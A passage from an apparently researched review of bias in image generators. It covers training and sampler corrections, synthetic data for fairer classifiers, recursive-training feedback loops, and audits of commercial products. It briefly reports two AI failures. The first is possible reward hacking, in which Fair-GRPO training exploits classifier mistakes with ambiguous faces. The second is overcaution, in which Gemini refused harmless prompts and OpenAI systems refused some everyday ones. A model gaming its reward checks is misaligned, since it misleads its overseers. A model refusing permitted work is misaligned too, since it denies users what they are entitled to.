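The factor ω_con grows with the size of a class, while ω_div shrinks. For two classes of 990 and 10 pictures, ω_con − ω_div is +1.96 for the large class and −1.96 for the small one. Training therefore pulls the two outputs together on the large class, so the general part has to handle it alone. It pushes them apart on the small class, so the reserved part has to contribute. The factors cancel in a balanced dataset. After training, the developer adds the two parts together, so generation is no slower than before.

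The split worked as intended. Removing the reserved part from a model trained on CIFAR-100 raised the FID from 18.7 to 29.4 for the rarest third of classes, but only from 11.7 to 11.9 for the most common third.

To test their method on faces, Hong and colleagues removed images from CelebA-HQ until it had 100 women for every man. They compared their method with class-balancing and with Oriented Calibration, another training method that transfers knowledge from common classes to rare ones.

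| Training method | FID for women | FID for men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| Class-balancing | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Oriented Calibration | 7.1 | 14.0 |
| Capacity Manipulation | 6.8 | 12.8 |

Capacity Manipulation improved the generated images of men without worsening those of women, but it closed only about a third of the gap between their scores. The gap is a rough measure, because the two scores are based on different sets of real photographs, and one set may be harder to match.

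The user chooses which class these models draw, so the experiment tests how well the model draws men, not how often. The method therefore complements a sampler that sets target shares. Because it uses no new photographs, it helps the network make better use of the few examples it has but can't supply a kind of person missing from them.

### Rewarding balanced output

In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address how often groups appear. They introduce a fairness index and a training method, Fair-GRPO, to improve scores on it.

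For the index, classifiers label each generated person's gender (two values), age (three) and race (five). The evenness of each attribute is its normalised entropy,

h = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where p_k is the share of category k and K is the number of categories. An even split scores 1 and a single category scores 0. A gender split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

The index is the square root of the product of two scores. The first is the evenness for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", taken as a geometric mean over the three attributes so that high scores on two don't cancel out a very low score on the third. The second is the 10th percentile, close to the worst result, when the same calculation is repeated for nine descriptions, including "aggressive", "poor", "professional" and "trustworthy".

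The second part shows biases that do not appear with neutral prompts. Of eight models that Chen and colleagues compared, SDXL had the most even output for neutral prompts, scoring 0.819, but it scored 0.287 with the descriptions, which was close to the worst result.

Fair-GRPO generates a group of N pictures from one prompt and gives each picture a reward for each attribute. Before some rescaling, the reward for a picture in category k is

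reward = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

where N_k is the number of pictures in that category. If eight of ten people are women, each picture of a man earns +1.39 and each picture of a woman −1.39. The training itself works much as in MiPO, the method that rewards unusual pictures, and it too changes only a small set of added weights.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the index rose from 0.521 to 0.677. If gender were the only attribute and every prompt had the same split, this would be a change from about 88/12 to about 82/18. The output improved but was still far from even. FLUX.1-dev, a rival model, scored about the same (0.678) without correction.

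Another limit is that the same classifiers supply both the reward and the final score. They labelled all three attributes correctly for about 90% of 518 test pictures, but training could still exploit their mistakes, for instance by producing ambiguous faces that they count as a rare group. Chen and colleagues checked for such exploitation by confirming that the index rose along with the reward, but exploitation would also raise the index. A count by human annotators or an unrelated classifier would be a better check.

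Second, the method can only reward pictures that the model already produces. If every nurse in a group is a woman, there is no picture of a male nurse to reinforce.

### Direct comparisons with samplers

Chen and colleagues compared Fair-GRPO with distribution guidance, Parihar and colleagues' sampler, which steers a batch of pictures towards target proportions. They also tested UCE, which edits the weights that connect words to pictures, and ordinary further training on labelled faces.

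| Correction | Where it acts | Index, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Index, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FID, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.655 | 0.521 | 143 |
| UCE | Weights | 0.651 | 0.577 | 137 |
| Distribution guidance | Sampler | 0.664 | 0.579 | 156 |
| Plain further training | Weights | not reported | 0.619 | 140 |
| Fair-GRPO | Weights | 0.788 | 0.677 | 135 |

The score of 0.619 for plain further training doesn't match the paper's formula, which gives 0.597 from the two component scores, but the ranking is the same with either value.

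Fair-GRPO clearly beat the sampler-based method, distribution guidance, on this index. Distribution guidance achieved a little over a third of Fair-GRPO's gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and almost none of it on version 1.5. It also made the FID worse, while Fair-GRPO improved it. However, UCE, which also changes the weights, did no better than distribution guidance on either model.

On text-to-image models, *Debias Anything* corrected the racial mix far better than distribution guidance, so distribution guidance is also a weak representative of samplers. Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the *Debias Anything* sampler. The two papers use different prompts and scores, so comparing their figures wouldn't show which method is better.

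Kim and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. The term that time-dependent reweighting adds to the training target can also go directly into the sampler:

corrected score = learned score + α·∇ log weight(x_t)

They used the same classifier both ways on long-tailed CIFAR-10. The sampler version, which they call "Fair-Diffusion", is their own adaptation and doesn't steer with words as the original *Fair Diffusion* does.

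| Correction | FID | Time for 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.99 | 7.5 minutes |
| In the sampler, α = 1 | 12.55 | 20.9 minutes |
| In the sampler, best α | 12.15 | 20.9 minutes |
| In training | 11.51 | 7.5 minutes |

At its best setting, the sampler achieved 57% of the improvement from training, and generation took nearly three times as long. If the classifier and the networks were perfect, the two versions would produce the same distribution. Training's advantage must therefore come from how well an imperfect network and classifier work together, not from aiming at a fairer distribution. Perhaps training averages out some of the classifier's errors over many pictures. The comparison is limited to small photographs of animals and vehicles, and an FID for the whole collection doesn't separate better proportions from better pictures.

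Um and colleagues compared minority guidance, their sampler for generating rare images, with class-balancing diffusion on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Their quality scores measure closeness to the most unusual real images, which favours minority guidance, whereas class-balancing diffusion is designed to generate every class well, including its typical members. A developer therefore couldn't use these scores to determine which method generates more convincing ordinary examples of a rare class.

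The main results for Capacity Manipulation and for class-balancing include no sampler correction, so they don't show how much of the quality gain a sampler could have achieved on the same model.

### Whether training corrections last

Some evidence suggests that Fair-GRPO works on new prompts. Chen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 neutral prompts, but it still raised the near-worst result for prompts with descriptions such as "aggressive" from 0.371 to 0.558, compared with 0.449 for distribution guidance. However, the test prompts follow the same template as the training prompts and ask for a close-up of one person, so the results don't show whether the correction would extend to images of a hospital ward or a crowd.

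The best evidence on changing a corrected model's sampler concerns class-balancing. Qin and colleagues replaced their usual 1,000-step sampler with a different, 100-step one. FID on CIFAR-100-LT barely changed, from 6.26 to 6.27, and recall rose from 0.57 to 0.61, although another quality score fell. But they requested each class by its label, so their test couldn't detect a change in the model's class proportions when no label is given. Roos and colleagues found that guidance and the number of steps can alter those proportions in an ordinary model, so increasing the guidance on a corrected model might bring back part of the skew.

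The main experiments on these methods don't test whether a correction survives further training on ordinary data, and there is indirect reason to doubt that it does. Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on about 50 reference pictures for the prompt "nurse", and it began to generate male nurses. If 50 pictures can do that, a similar number of stereotyped pictures could plausibly undo a correction. A later developer might do this by accident, for example by training the model on a hospital's existing brochures.

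A user may not need to retrain the model to remove the correction. Fair-GRPO stores its correction in added weights, which developers often distribute as a separate file, and deleting that file restores the original model. Merging the added weights into the network makes the correction harder to remove, but users may still be able to download the original model.

There is even less evidence on whether these corrections remove stereotypes inside the network. Fair-GRPO's score depends only on finished pictures, so it can't distinguish a network that has lost an association from one that has learned to override it. MiPO's gains in classifying unusual animals and vehicles suggest an internal change, but not in stereotypes. Researchers could compare how strongly a network links "nurse" with women before and after a correction. They could also repeat Hong and colleagues' deletion test on the corrected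 model. If deleting a few small weights brought the old skew back, the correction would have overridden the association without removing it.

### When each kind of correction makes sense

A sampler correction often takes little computing time to set up. For CIFAR-10, Um and colleagues prepared minority guidance in 23 minutes on one processor, and generating each picture then took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.12. The correction is also easy to reverse, because the developer can change a setting the same day if a target turns out to be wrong. The developer can also use different targets for different purposes.

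Fair-GRPO, by contrast, builds its target into the model's weights. The published version's target is an equal split among five racial categories, one of which is "Others". Few countries have such a population, and many users would want a different target. Chen and colleagues say the reward can use other targets, but each new one would require more training.

Changing the sampler also helps people who can't retrain a model because they lack the data, hardware or permission, but they still need access to the individual sampling steps. A customer who can only send prompts to a commercial service has to change the prompt or sort the finished pictures instead.

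A sampler correction takes little computing to set up, but the total can be large for a busy service. Training happens once, while a slower sampler adds computing to every picture. Chen and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the sampler version needed nearly three times as much computing per picture and gave worse results.

The strongest reason to prefer correcting a model in training is that it may have learned too little about a group, which a sampler can't fix. But training corrections vary in how well they address this. Fair-GRPO mainly changes proportions, as a sampler does, and Capacity Manipulation makes better use of existing pictures. Only a method that adds new photographs, such as reweighting with a well-chosen reference set, can teach a model about people absent from its training data.

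Because the methods address different faults, a developer could combine them, using new photographs and reserved capacity to improve how a model draws a group, and a sampler to set how often the group appears. The closest any of these papers comes to testing such a combination is an experiment that varied the strength of guidance. With class-balancing training, Qin and colleagues got an FID of 6.75 at a guidance strength of 2.0, better than the ordinary model's best of 7.38 at any strength. In one class of low to medium frequency, strong guidance made the ordinary model's pictures almost exact copies of a training photograph, whereas the class-balanced model's pictures stayed more varied. A model that has learned a class better may therefore also tolerate stronger steering, which would make a sampler correction more useful after retraining than before it.

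## Tests of whether generated minority examples make other systems fairer

Developers use generated pictures to train systems that help decide who gets a job or a treatment, so under-representation in those pictures could lead to allocative harm. If a diagnostic classifier performs poorly for a group because its training data include few members of that group, adding generated examples might improve it. The added pictures would have to be accurate and correctly labelled, and the classifier would have to learn something from them that it doesn't learn from the real ones.

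### The CelebA test

Several papers on samplers that seek out rare images test this idea in the same way. The researchers train ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, to predict all 40 CelebA labels, first on real photographs alone and then with added generated faces labelled by an off-the-shelf classifier. Um and colleagues added 50,000 faces from each of three samplers, and Park and Um extended the comparison with 30,000 faces from JEPA guidance.

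Accuracy reveals little about rare labels, because a classifier that never recognised a bald head would still be right about 98% of the time. The papers therefore also report F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each reported figure is an average over three training runs. The last column applies the formula to the average precision and recall.

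| Faces added | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | F1 from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| 50,000 from ordinary sampling | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.756 |
| 50,000 from self-guidance | 0.903 | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| 50,000 from Boost-and-Skip | 0.902 | 0.819 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| 30,000 from JEPA guidance | 0.902 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

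Faces from the ordinary sampler didn't help, but faces from the other samplers did. The same off-the-shelf classifier labelled all of them, so the gain can't be explained by the extra pictures alone or by what the classifier had already learned. In this test, changing only the sampler improved another system's accuracy, but the gain was small, about half a percentage point, and the tables don't show how much the three runs varied.

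JEPA guidance's large lead on F1 may partly reflect a difference in how the score was calculated. In the other four rows, the reported F1 is 0.013 or 0.014 below the figure calculated from the averages in the last column, as expected if Park and Um calculated F1 for each label and then averaged. In the JEPA row, the two figures are the same. If they calculated that score differently, the comparable F1 would be about 0.76, which would still be the best in the table, but only narrowly.

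The test is weak evidence about fairness. The scores are averages over labels as different as smiling and neckties, and neither paper breaks them down by social group. A classifier could get better at spotting hats on men and worse at spotting them on women, and its average could still rise. The comparison also omits giving the rare real photographs more weight, which would take less computation.

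### Steering towards what the classifier finds difficult

*Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) introduced a sampler that targets a classifier's weaknesses. It uses feedback from the classifier to steer the generation of each image, and the classifier later trains on those images. One version favours images for which the classifier's predictions have high entropy, meaning it is uncertain which label is correct.

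In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) compared this sampler with their own method, DecoupleGen, which changes the generator's weights. DecoupleGen fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a single photograph until invented words stand for the object and its surroundings. The developer can then use those words to request the same object in different surroundings. One test used NICO, a collection of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting, with some combinations rare. For each method, the researchers added 229,000 generated pictures to even out how often each combination appeared.

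| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| Best rebalancing method without generated pictures | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary text-to-image pictures | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| Feedback guidance | 85.3% | 49.2% |
| DecoupleGen | 85.8% | 49.2% |

Using ordinary generated pictures to even out the numbers did not improve accuracy for the worst-served combination. Feedback guidance raised that accuracy by 14 points, matching fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence that changing the sampler helps than the CelebA test, because it measures the worst-served group directly. However, a method that used only the real pictures achieved more than half of that gain.

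Fine-tuning did better on COCO, a collection of crowded everyday scenes. Classifiers trained on it are poor at recognising objects without their usual companions, such as skis without a skier. On such pictures, average precision (out of 100) was 24.1 with ordinary training, 25.6 with feedback guidance and 27.2 with DecoupleGen, when each method added 18,000 pictures. Feedback guidance tended to produce large, prominent objects in simple scenes, unlike the real photographs.

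DecoupleGen's advantage depended partly on checking the generated pictures. When Liang and colleagues stopped discarding pictures that still contained the usual companion, its score fell to 25.7. With 96,000 checked pictures, it reached 29.5. Giving more weight to the rare real pictures produced a score of 28.2, but it lowered the score on pictures with the usual companions from 64.8 to 59.9, whereas DecoupleGen raised that score to 66.4.

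The generated pictures also introduced new associations, such as wine glasses with dining tables. The groups in these tests are objects in settings, not people. With people, the generated pictures might similarly show female doctors all standing in the same kind of office, which would give a classifier a new shortcut.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

One reason Um and colleagues give for generating minority examples is to improve the diagnosis of rare conditions. In their experiment on brain scans, switching from ordinary sampling to minority guidance produced more scans with severe shrinkage of the brain. The main paper measures only how realistic and how rare the images are. It reports no test of a diagnostic classifier trained on them, so it doesn't show whether they would improve diagnosis. Minority guidance also works without disease labels, so someone would have to label each generated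 scan before a classifier could learn from it.

The studies that do measure diagnosis rely on fine-tuned generators. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on X-rays with captions such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing pneumonia". They generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each disease label. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. As the synthetic share of one classifier's training data rose from 0% to 100%, its AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The gap fell from 0.030 to 0.003 between men and women, from 0.062 to 0.010 between racial groups, and from 0.058 to 0.008 between age groups.

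These reductions are large but hard to interpret. Only about 10% of the synthetic X-rays carry demographic information, so the set mainly balances diseases, not groups of people. Rehman and colleagues also compare their classifiers' gaps with those of other published models, which differ in more than their training data. Their classifiers' average AUC in that comparison is about 0.90, which matches their score on synthetic X-rays but is higher than the 0.82 to 0.86 they scored on three collections of real ones. The fairness figures may therefore come from synthetic X-rays, which would make them poor evidence about real patients.

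Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They fine-tuned a newer version of Stable Diffusion on about 67,000 X-rays from one Boston hospital, using prompts that gave the patient's age, race and sex as well as the findings. For each real report, they then wrote eight prompts, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Other classifiers checked each picture's apparent age, race and sex against the prompt. The researchers dropped prompts that kept failing this check, which left 565,154 synthetic X-rays. Fine-tuning enabled the model to draw the groups, but the balance between them came from the prompts and the check, which both act at generation time.

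Each racial group started with 155,928 prompts. The Black, Hispanic and White groups each lost fewer than 300, while the Asian group lost 58,025, or 37%, which left it with the fewest synthetic X-rays. The Asian group also had the fewest real X-rays for the generator to learn from, only 2,452. The researchers suggest this shortage caused the losses, though the race classifier may also have made mistakes.

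Moroianu and colleagues found that training on synthetic X-rays first and real ones afterwards worked better than mixing the two. At the Boston hospital, the AUC was 0.772 with real data alone, 0.770 with the mixture and 0.798 with synthetic X-rays first. On a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, training on synthetic X-rays first raised the AUC from 0.661 to 0.726.

The measure of fairness was how often the classifier wrongly reported that a sick patient had no disease. The gap in this rate between the best-served and worst-served groups fell by 19.3% on average across the tests. In Boston, among groups defined by sex and race, it fell from 26 to 21 percentage points. Other measures improved less or not at all. The gap in AUC between the same groups stayed at 0.149, and among groups defined by sex and age in the PadChest collection, it rose from 0.295 to 0.315. AUC improved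 significantly for all eight groups in Boston except Asian women.

The study supports the claim that generated examples can reduce a kind of allocative harm, since a missed diagnosis can keep a patient from getting treatment. It is less clear that balance produced the benefit, because every training strategy used either the balanced set or no synthetic images. The improvement could have come simply from having more X-rays.

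### Skin disease

Skin disease is a harder case because conditions look different on different skin tones. In *FairSkin*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) sorted photographs of five diseases into African, Asian and Caucasian groups. The 15 resulting categories had 12 to 412 pictures each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these photographs and added the images it generated to a classifier's training data.

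*FairSkin* measures disparity by adding up how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate. Adding pictures from an ordinarily fine-tuned model raised the disparity from 18.2 to 25.0. That model's pictures of African patients were also less realistic, with an FID of 126 compared with 81 for Caucasian patients. Showing the generator rare categories more often during training reduced the disparity to 15.3. The full *FairSkin* method, which adds a class-balancing term to training and adjusts the mix of pictures that the classifier sees, reduced it to 10.0. These corrections were made in training, and they improved the FID for African patients only to 115.

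The disparity measure is flawed because diseases can be more common in one group than in another, in which case even a perfect classifier would have a disparity. The tests were also small. Zhang, Yao and colleagues set aside a tenth of each category, which is about one picture in the smallest. They report that accuracy rose slightly, but this conflicts with their combined score, defined as accuracy divided by one plus the disparity. That score implies that accuracy fell from about 98% to 85%. If it did, the classifier treated groups more equally by getting worse overall, which is not much of an improvement.

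In *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026), Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo report a much larger gain for rare diseases. They fine-tuned a model to redraw the lesion in a photograph while keeping the surrounding skin, and generated enough pictures to even out the number across eight diseases. Accuracy on the rarest, a benign growth with 239 real pictures, rose from 61% to 88%. But "minority" here means a rare disease, and the results aren't broken down by skin tone. Because the method reuses the skin from existing photographs, it would probably reproduce any shortage of dark skin in those photographs.

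### Feedback loops

Generated images end up on the web and in datasets, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Rare groups can gradually disappear from the data as a result, even if every model reproduces its training data faithfully.

Suppose that two pictures in a dataset of 100 show a rare group, and that a model learns this 2% share exactly. A second model then trains on 100 of the first model's outputs. Four of those might happen to show the group, but there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none will. The group's share can recover in later rounds if even one picture shows it, but if none do, the next model has no examples to learn from. If each model learns only from the one before, the chance that the group has disappeared reaches about 53% after five rounds. These losses would not be visible in the average share over many such chains, which stays at 2%.

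Systematic errors make this worse. If each model shows the group 10% less often than its training data does, the average share falls from 2% to 1.2% in five rounds. If half of every training set is new real pictures, the average share instead settles at about 1.6%, and the group can return after disappearing by chance. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation, cutting the noising or denoising process short, is enough by itself to make successive models drift away from the real data.

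Counting a group's generated examples may not reveal that its most typical members have become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained models on a mixture of fresh pictures of clothing and the previous model's output, some of which they had randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the real data. The alterations had caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags and had made the pictures of actual bags less typical.

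Social bias can also grow from round to round. For *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. They scored how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. When the model generated biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model had also become worse at recognising professions in general.

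Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was still improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model predicts its own writing more easily. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% in one version and to 25% in the other. The model was therefore losing general knowledge as its bias grew, although after the first round bias had changed much more.

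Filtering generated data, which developers often do to prevent this kind of decline, can speed up the loss of rare groups. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study organisations, such as hospitals, that can compare generated data only with their own incomplete records. They prove that selecting the data that best match those records discards rare cases and accelerates the collapse. Less diversity was lost when several organisations built a shared reference without exchanging their raw data. The check on synthetic X-rays, which removed mostly Asian patients, could also speed up the loss of rare groups if developers applied it in every round.

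Some evidence suggests that deliberately including minorities helps. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot simulated successive generations of models and found that minority groups could lose representation even when the original data were unbiased. Choosing representative batches of training data reduced the unfairness. This changes what the next model learns from, but not how a generator draws its images. The CelebA test of rarity-seeking samplers covers only one round, so it can't show whether their benefit would last or their errors would build up.

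In principle, a sampler that sets a group's share could keep the group from disappearing by chance, as it does in the example, by ensuring that exactly two of every 100 pictures show it. But this would not protect variety within the group. Suppose half the people in the group use a wheelchair and half have a prosthetic limb. With two pictures per round, there is an even chance that both will show the same disability, and the next model would then have no pictures of the other to train on. A sampler that favors rare outputs might preserve more of this variety, but only while the model can still generate it.

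## What audits of deployed systems find

Most people use image generators through a company's app, where they can't see the weights, the sampler or the training data. Auditors send these products prompts and count what appears in the images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises two early audits from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depicted occupations according to historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that men and White people dominated pictures of 150 occupations.

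### Who appears in the pictures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, on prompts such as "a doctor" that don't specify gender or race.

| Pictures of one person | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts whose 20 pictures included more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

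The newer product drew a wider range of people, but East Asian people became rarer. Gender also varied much less within a single prompt than across all prompts. For 54% of prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. OpenAI scored the evenness of each prompt's results from 0 to 1, and the average for gender was 0.27. If every prompt had matched the overall split of 79% men, the score would have been 0.74. The model must therefore have drawn almost only men for many prompts and almost only women for some others.

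Outside researchers have found even narrower defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 1,600 pictures each with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". A classifier labelled about 96% of the people from each product as White. The people were 71% men in OpenAI's pictures and 94% women in Google's.

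Changing the wording of the prompt could reverse the gender skew of OpenAI's product, which produced 99% men for "a human being" but 27.5% for "someone". Google's product never produced more than 13.5% men. An auditor who tried only "someone" would have concluded that both products favour women.

The figures for race are less reliable. Skin tones in Google's pictures averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 on a ten-point scale, depending on the prompt, yet the classifier labelled nobody in them as Black. Balestrio thinks that make-up explains some of the darker readings, but the classifier may also have labelled too many people as White.

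These two studies used different prompts and labelling, and perhaps the safeguards differed too, so they don't show that the share of White people in OpenAI's images rose from 67% to 97%. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the developer interface and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards for the same model.

Gupta and Brown compared models over time more cleanly by running four generations of Stable Diffusion on the same 20 occupations, with 2,000 pictures from each generation. Men were 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. Across all four, men were 58% of the people shown in jobs held mostly by women. Women hold 48% of US science jobs but were 1% to 18% of the scientists shown. The newest version was the least skewed towards men on average, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80% to 88% in earlier versions.

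Gupta and Brown used 30 steps and a guidance strength of 7.5 throughout. Roos and colleagues found that these settings can change the proportions, so users with other settings may see a different trend. Gupta and Brown also tried OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations and report 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the open models. That would be an improvement, but I wouldn't put much weight on it because the 100 pictures they describe can't produce a figure of 68.5%.

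Two other comparisons suggest that the skew isn't confined to one company. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) covers DALL-E 3, Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and reports that results differed significantly from an even gender split in more than 110 of 120 cases. A model that exactly matched a lopsided workforce would also fail that test. In the examples from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), four generators all produced a male politician and a thin woman trying on a dress when the prompts didn't specify those details.

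### How the people look

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators make some groups look more attractive than others, using 51,300 faces from 27 systems, including products from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. Neural networks trained to predict people's attractiveness ratings scored the faces.

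The scoring networks rated White faces above Nigerian faces on both main scores for all 27 generators. Bias in the networks could produce this gap, so the study also ran them on photographs of real people. On one score, the gap between White and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated faces. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. Bias in the networks therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap in generated faces.

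Alvero and colleagues also found that automated scores and human ratings gave opposite results on whether Midjourney had improved. Generated faces score as more attractive than real ones, which matters because seeing the most attractive generated faces made participants in a hiring experiment rate real candidates lower. Between versions 6 and 8, Midjourney's excess attractiveness over real photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in the human ratings.

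### Corrections that companies have tried

To make DALL·E 2 safer, OpenAI removed graphic and explicit images from its training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this filtering sometimes made the company's models generate more men and fewer women. OpenAI developed a way to counteract this effect before training.

*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a correction that OpenAI added outside the model in 2022. It was "applied at the system level" when a prompt mentioned a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender, and was meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but that could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

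OpenAI was more open about its method when it released DALL-E 3 in October 2023. People in early trial images were mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to rewrite vague prompts with more diverse descriptions. The mostly male results in the 2025 comparison came from a different set of prompts. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI scored several versions on how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. New instructions alone raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, partly because the second model would have made the product slower.

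DALL-E 3 also had a sampler correction, but it targeted sexualised pictures rather than the share of any group. Harmless prompts sometimes produced such pictures, particularly of women. When a classifier detected one, the system ran the prompt again and used a classifier to steer the denoising away from sexualised content. OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke the problem, but doesn't give the earlier rate. OpenAI was therefore willing to use guidance in a consumer product, at least for the small share of pictures that needed a second attempt.

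Google's attempt to correct under-representation produced historically inaccurate pictures. In February 2024, it began letting Gemini app users generate pictures of people with a model called Imagen 2. Users soon posted pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and Founding Fathers who weren't white, as MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) recounts. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launch.

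Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan, a senior vice president, didn't say whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the prompts or both. Either change could cause the first fault. A rule that adds variety whenever the user hasn't named a race treats "a firefighter" and "a German soldier in 1943" alike, even though the historical setting of the second implies a race. Refusals are a separate fault and need a different fix.

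OpenAI later tested for the first fault with prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people had the expected attributes in 92% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 97% of 4o image generation's. 4o image generation also drew a wider range of people for open-ended prompts, so greater variety doesn't have to make historical pictures less accurate. The test prompts may have been easy, though, and OpenAI considers the test to have little room left to show improvement.

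### Rewritten prompts as a source of stereotypes

Rewriting the prompt can also introduce bias. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied this rewriting in DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. A language model expands, translates or otherwise edits the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Users typically can't turn this off, and they can see the new text only through the developer interface.

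The researchers wrote 280 English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They made a version of each prompt for 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as Spanish with Mexico and Spanish with Spain, and native speakers checked the translations. This gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages in all, including the English originals. They collected results from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Imagen answered every prompt. The two OpenAI systems refused between 1% and 2% of prompts, and they refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places more often than others.

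Their first score measures how far naming a place changes the rewritten prompt:

markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt with no place, rewritten prompt with a place)

The formula compares embeddings, so two texts with the same meaning score close to 0. The United States had the lowest average in every system, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47. The low American score suggests that the rewriters describe an unspecified place much as they would describe the United States. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Finland should look different from one in Texas.

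The second score measures whether a rewriter keeps adding the same few words:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place, and spread is the share of prompts that receive at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If prevalence is 18% and spread is 90%, the score is their average, 0.54. Swiss and Nordic places scored about that high because words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" were added to nearly every prompt. Finnish prompts about advertising or politics gained mentions of snow and birch trees. The distinctive words for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and those for Mexico included "sombrero" and "mariachi".

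The Swiss and the Finns are hardly marginalised, so this kind of flattening isn't the same as disadvantage. It also has little to do with rarity, since the rewriter adds the cliché more often than it would appear in a varied set of pictures.

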